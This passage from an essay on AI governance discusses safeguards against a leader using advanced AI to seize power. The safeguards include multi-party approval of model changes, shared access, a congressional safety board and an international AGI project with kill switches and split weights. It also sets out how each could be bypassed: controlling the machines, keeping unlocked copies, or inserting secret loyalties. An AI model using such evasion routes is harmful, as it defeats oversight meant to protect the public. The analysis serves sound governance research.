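Most proposals instead try to make tampering require several people's consent. Forethought recommends that different teams write the specification, turn it into training material and train the model. Several people would review all the code, and regular checks of the model's fingerprint would reveal later changes. Someone who wanted to insert a secret loyalty would then probably need accomplices, perhaps including some of the people assigned to look for one. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says security measures such as requiring several people to approve critical updates need little new research and mainly have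 to be put in place, while auditing is a much harder scientific problem. A developer could therefore divide control of training well before anyone can reliably audit a finished model.

Separate teams still answer to the same chief executive. Forethought wants people to keep control of the different stages even after AI can do all the work, but it admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It expects the safeguards to help anyway, partly because many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy chance. This seems plausible, since a leader who would have to corrupt three teams may never try, although a determined one might reorganize the company.

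Adding AI guards therefore does not remove the need for someone to check the guards. As with Genoa's hired magistrate, the arrangement holds only if the parties to it have power of their own.

### Three approvals for one change

Suppose a developer may change its model's rules only if the chief executive, a safety board and an outside trustee all approve. The chief executive proposes a change that would make the model obey him personally. The board and the trustee are each 10% likely to approve it, through error or pressure, and they decide independently. The chance that both approve is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

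| Arrangement | Board approves | Trustee approves | Chance that the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve, and they are independent | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Any two of the three are enough | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| The chief executive appoints an obedient board | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| He appoints an obedient board and trustee | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| He appoints neither, but controls the machines | 10% | 10% | Up to 100% |

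Choosing the board makes the change ten times as likely to succeed, even though the rules still require three approvals. If he also chooses the trustee, the approvals are a formality. His influence can also be less obvious. If the board and the trustee both rely on the same misleading report from his staff, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the 1% could rise toward 10%.

If he controls the machines, he may not need their approval. His engineers or AI systems can load the altered model after the trustee has said no. The trustee needs a physical or cryptographic way to enforce her refusal, such as a key that the model needs to run. Even that may not be enough, because the machines have to unlock a model to run it, and whoever controls them may be able to keep an unlocked copy.

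The arrangement also slows honest work. If the board and the trustee each approve 95% of good changes, about 10% will be blocked, and some may be urgent repairs. The developer will want an exception for emergencies. A chief executive who decides what counts as an emergency can then bypass the board and the trustee, just as a president could bypass Katyal's consultation rule.

### Sharing access and authority

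Forethought wants several institutions to have access to the strongest models, so that no small group has them to itself. If an ability is too dangerous to release, the developer would still share it with auditors, many of its own employees and officials from different branches of government. But if they use the models on the developer's computers, the developer can cut them off. They would notice immediately, but they would already have lost the AI they needed to respond. An institution running its own copy on its own machines would be in a stronger position, though every extra copy gives thieves another target.

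Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would make an AGI project run by the United States government safer. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. The project's technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to proceed at each of four stages: before training a model, after its initial training, before using it internally and before giving it wider permissions. Ideally, even junior technical staff could halt a training run, and increasingly senior people would have to approve longer pauses.

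An inspector general has no comparable power to block. But Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's appointments on bodies such as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates the safety board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. She wrote nine months before *Trump v. Slaughter*. A board that licensed AI training would probably be exercising executive power, so the president could now dismiss its members at will. He would also control the machines, because the project would belong to the executive branch.

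Congress could require another body to approve any dismissal, as it did for the director of Voice of America, but this would help only if the president could not replace that body. Hastings-Woodhouse's report does not cover concentration of power. Her board makes more sense as protection against accidents, which a president also wants to avoid.

### A project that several countries control

Control of an AI project could be shared with foreign governments, which a president cannot dismiss. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite communications organization that dates from the 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International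 AGI Governance* does not claim that Intelsat is a clearly better precedent than others, such as the physics laboratory CERN.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as changing the AI's basic rules, releasing its weights or deploying it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders. The United States could therefore block a major decision but not make one alone.

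The proposal backs up these votes with physical measures, specifically to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. Half of the project's data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them.

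*AGI and World Government* argues that each country's votes should be fixed because a country with AGI might be able to create digital citizens very quickly, and one person, one vote would then give power to whichever country's population grew fastest. The arrangement would be temporary. The members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then they should know more, and AI could help them with the design.

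The founders are more independent than the trustee in the three-party example. They have their own armies and taxes, and some make equipment that the chip industry cannot do without. If the United States seized the data centers on its territory, the other founders would soon know, and they could shut down the remaining data centers and stop supplying parts.

That might not be enough, because half of the computing power would be on American soil, and a government that held the buildings might disable the kill switches or keep an unlocked copy of the model. The time limit has a similar weakness. The other members could enforce it only if they still had some leverage when it ran out, and an AGI that could design and make its own chips might have removed most of that leverage by then.

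The plan would also deliberately create a sole AGI developer, because members would agree to ban the training of frontier models outside the project. Forethought accepts this mainly because a project without close rivals could slow down at dangerous moments. Davidson told AXRP that a very well-designed single project might carry less risk of a coup than present arrangements, but that several regulated projects would probably be safer still. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would leave AGI development to one or more companies under rules set by a government. Their shareholders, spread across many countries, would need a court to enforce their rights.

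### Where an outside enforcer comes back in

Almost all of these safeguards eventually depend on somebody outside the developer.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it | Who would notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals and published rules | The developer, by retraining the model | Staff who see the training, if any remain | Refuse to help, or tell outsiders |
| Audits | The developer, by withdrawing access | The auditors, at once | Publish a warning, or ask a regulator to act |
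| Deposited weights | The developer, by ceasing to deposit new models | Whoever holds the copies | Test the old copies and report the gap |
| Shared access | The developer, by closing accounts | Everyone who loses access | Use their own copies, if they have any |
| Board created by Congress | The president, by dismissing members | The board and Congress | Sue, hold hearings or cut off money |
| International project | The United States, by seizing its data centers | The other members | Shut down the other sites and withhold equipment |

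Law-following AI needs regulators to test it and courts to say what the law means. Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup, which is useful only if those parties can respond. The international project relies less on courts, but it depends on foreign governments instead. If nobody in the last column can act, only the trained refusals, the division of work among teams and any keys that let leaders block one another remain. These could still slow a leader down and force him to find accomplices, who might refuse.

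Anyone who is meant to hold a key or a veto needs to get it early, because a developer that already had AGI and no rivals would have little reason to grant one. California and Delaware, for example, had the most leverage over OpenAI while it still needed their consent to restructure.
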